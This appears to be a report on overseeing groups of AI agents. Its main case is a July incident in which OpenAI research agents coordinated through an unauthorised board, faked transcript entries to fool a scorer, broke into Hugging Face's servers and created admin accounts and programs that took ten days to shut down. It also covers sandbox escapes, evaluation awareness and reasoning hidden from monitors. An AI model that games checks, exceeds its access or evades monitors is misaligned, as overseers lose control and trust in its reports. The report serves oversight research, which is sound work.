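Divided evenly, $400,000 comes to about $300 per transcript, so investigating one agent would be cheap, and a person could read the important parts. A group is harder to investigate because of the connections between agents. Twelve hundred agents form about 720,000 pairs, and any agent on the board might have influenced any other. METR found messages and fragments of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, and it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones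 that people can investigate by hand.

A single agent is also easier to study by experiment than a group. Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put the model into simulated versions of that test and questioned it. They found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. To repeat the July incident, OpenAI would have to run more than a thousand agents together, and the group might well develop differently the second time.

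### The evidence that groups leave

Agents that work together usually have to communicate, and their messages provide evidence that would not exist if an agent worked alone. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the July agents' unauthorised communication through its software service used the part that METR examined.

METR used this second record to check the first. It picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An investigator who has only a lone agent's transcript can't tell from the transcript itself that part of it is missing.

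The check mattered because at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries. The agents had developed a way to fool the scorer by making a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The group made this problem worse because agents that could not have invented the technique could copy it from the board. But investigators could also search the board for signs of more ambitious tampering. METR saw none there, although it did not search thoroughly.

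Messages are useful evidence only if people can find and understand them. Some July agents also passed information through outside services, and the experiments with favourite numbers suggest that agents may sometimes influence one another through messages that look meaningless. The copy of the board that METR used dated from 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control over OpenAI's systems to edit the board fairly easily, though METR thinks it unlikely that they did.

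### Deciding who is responsible

Even an investigator who understood everything that happened could find it hard to say which agent caused the breach of Hugging Face. One agent posted the credentials. Another confirmed a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers but did not use it. Soon afterwards, an agent used it, and another wrote a tool for sending further commands. Hundreds of others were working on the same problem, so another agent might have taken the place of any one of these. Removing one contribution at a time could therefore make every contribution look unimportant, as with the repeated messages that Chidichimo studied.

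For many purposes, it does not matter which agent was responsible, because agents cannot pay damages and a developer that wants to prevent a repeat will retrain the model rather than one copy of it. It matters more which people should answer for the result. In July that was fairly clear, because OpenAI trained the agents, chose their tasks and ran the computers. Responsibility would be harder to assign for a price cartel among agents from several companies if no owner asked for a cartel and each agent only followed the others.

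Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that responsibility sometimes cannot be assigned at all. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, one for each person or AI agent involved, and impose four conditions:

- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have given the outcome when they acted.
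- Non-vacuity: at least one share is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop, in which at least one person and one AI agent influence each other, directly or through others. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score multiplies the extent to which it acts outside what people would approve by the extent to which it forms its beliefs independently of them. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the conditions contradict each other when

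Λ > 1 − 1/n.

For example, with three members and Λ = 0.7, each member's share is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

None of the paper's three main examples exceeds this limit. The hospital has a Λ of 0.175 and the trading firm 0.621, both below the limit of 0.667 for a loop of three, and the government office has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga produce a failure by raising the autonomy of the trading agents to 0.7. They also run the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups. This tests whether the mathematics is consistent, but they acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the mathematics describes real systems.

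The main weakness is that the foreseeability and completeness conditions can conflict even when there is only one agent. Suppose an agent acting alone runs a command that it thinks has a 30% chance of wiping a database, and it does. Foreseeability limits the agent's share of responsibility to 0.3, while completeness requires it to be 1. Most people would resolve this by dropping the limit. We hold a drunk driver fully responsible for hitting a pedestrian, even though the chance of hitting anyone on that trip was small. Courts can also hold each of several wrongdoers liable for all of the harm they caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of completeness, but it fits badly with shares that add up to 1.

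The theorem also gives little support to the idea that responsibility is harder to assign in larger groups. The limit rises from 0.667 for a loop of three to 0.9 for a loop of ten, because more members can take a share. The proof covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, whereas a company that trains agents and sets their tasks affects nearly everything they do. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the contradiction disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem is therefore better read as an argument for holding groups or their owners responsible than as proof that nobody can be.

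### Stopping the group

OpenAI needed ten days to finish shutting down the agents and models involved. An alert on 19 July led its staff to the ExploitGym tests, which they stopped shortly afterwards. Early on 20 July, they shut down six programs agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. They then blocked the tests from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July, they stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic.

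A lone agent could also have created accounts and hidden programs. The group was harder to stop mainly because its work could continue after its members were gone, as the break-in on 19 July showed. Overseers therefore have to remove anything a new agent could use to continue a group's work.

OpenAI's new rules reverse the judgement that its staff made on 27 June. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. It is still developing rules that will list the behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs. Under such a rule, the message board would have been a reason to act even if every message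 on it had looked harmless.

An hour would have been fast enough in July. The agents took about 11 hours to get from the first leak at Hugging Face to running commands there, and most of the next 13 to gain control over several groups of servers. But an hour would have been too slow for the flash crash of 2010. The rules also depend on OpenAI controlling all the agents. If a group's agents belong to different companies, each company can stop only its own, and it may not want to be the first to do so.

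### Single agents are also getting harder to oversee

Single agents are also becoming harder to oversee, and any comparison with groups has to allow for this. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

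One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of AISI's results, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take at most about six minutes. AISI also tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox when a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

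Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes results in which a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though it did not necessarily behave differently in all of them. A figure from Anthropic's own audits, discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), is a better guide to whether this awareness affects behavior. In 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model connected its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

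Groups could in principle make this problem worse, because one agent that recognises a test can tell the rest. But if a model already suspects a test 96% of the time on its own, a group can add very little. The July agents also show that awareness of a test does not always make agents behave well, since they attacked Hugging Face even though they knew they were being tested.

As agents write down less of their reasoning, groups could become easier to oversee than lone agents. OpenAI's claim that it would have caught the July agents depends on those agents having written down what they intended. An agent that can plan without writing leaves much less for a monitor to read, but if it needs help from other agents, it still has to tell them something. This advantage would disappear if agents learned to cooperate without messages or in a code that people could not read.

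### Whether developers test groups before release

Developers do at least limited testing of groups of agents before release. During Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, Andon Labs had the model compete against other agents in a simulated market. But system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety, contain many findings about one model at a time. For instance, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. This finding may be relevant to a group, but it does not show what fifty copies of the model would tell one another.

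Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. None is specifically about groups of agents. The closest is that Anthropic expects little harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which can include the presence of other agents. Anthropic's August experiments with groups were research, not a condition for releasing a model, and the company said at the time that it knew very little about how agents behave in complex settings with many others. OpenAI plans to expand its training and testing of interactions between agents, partly so that agents can resist messages from unverified sources.

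Outside researchers have built more tests of this kind. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 sets of safety tests and found that nine get their difficulty from interaction between agents. Only five of the 40 run agents with real tools in isolated computing environments or on live systems, yet they found that more realistic tests tend to reveal more unsafe behaviour. When they ran twelve models through four sets of single-agent tests, there was essentially no agreement among the results about which models were safest.

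Thorough testing of groups would also take many more tests. A developer with five models can test each one alone in five sets of tests. Those models can form 35 groups of three if copies are allowed, and testing each group in the 13 arrangements that Hagag and colleagues compared would take 455 sets, even without changing which model plays which role. Some outside testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).
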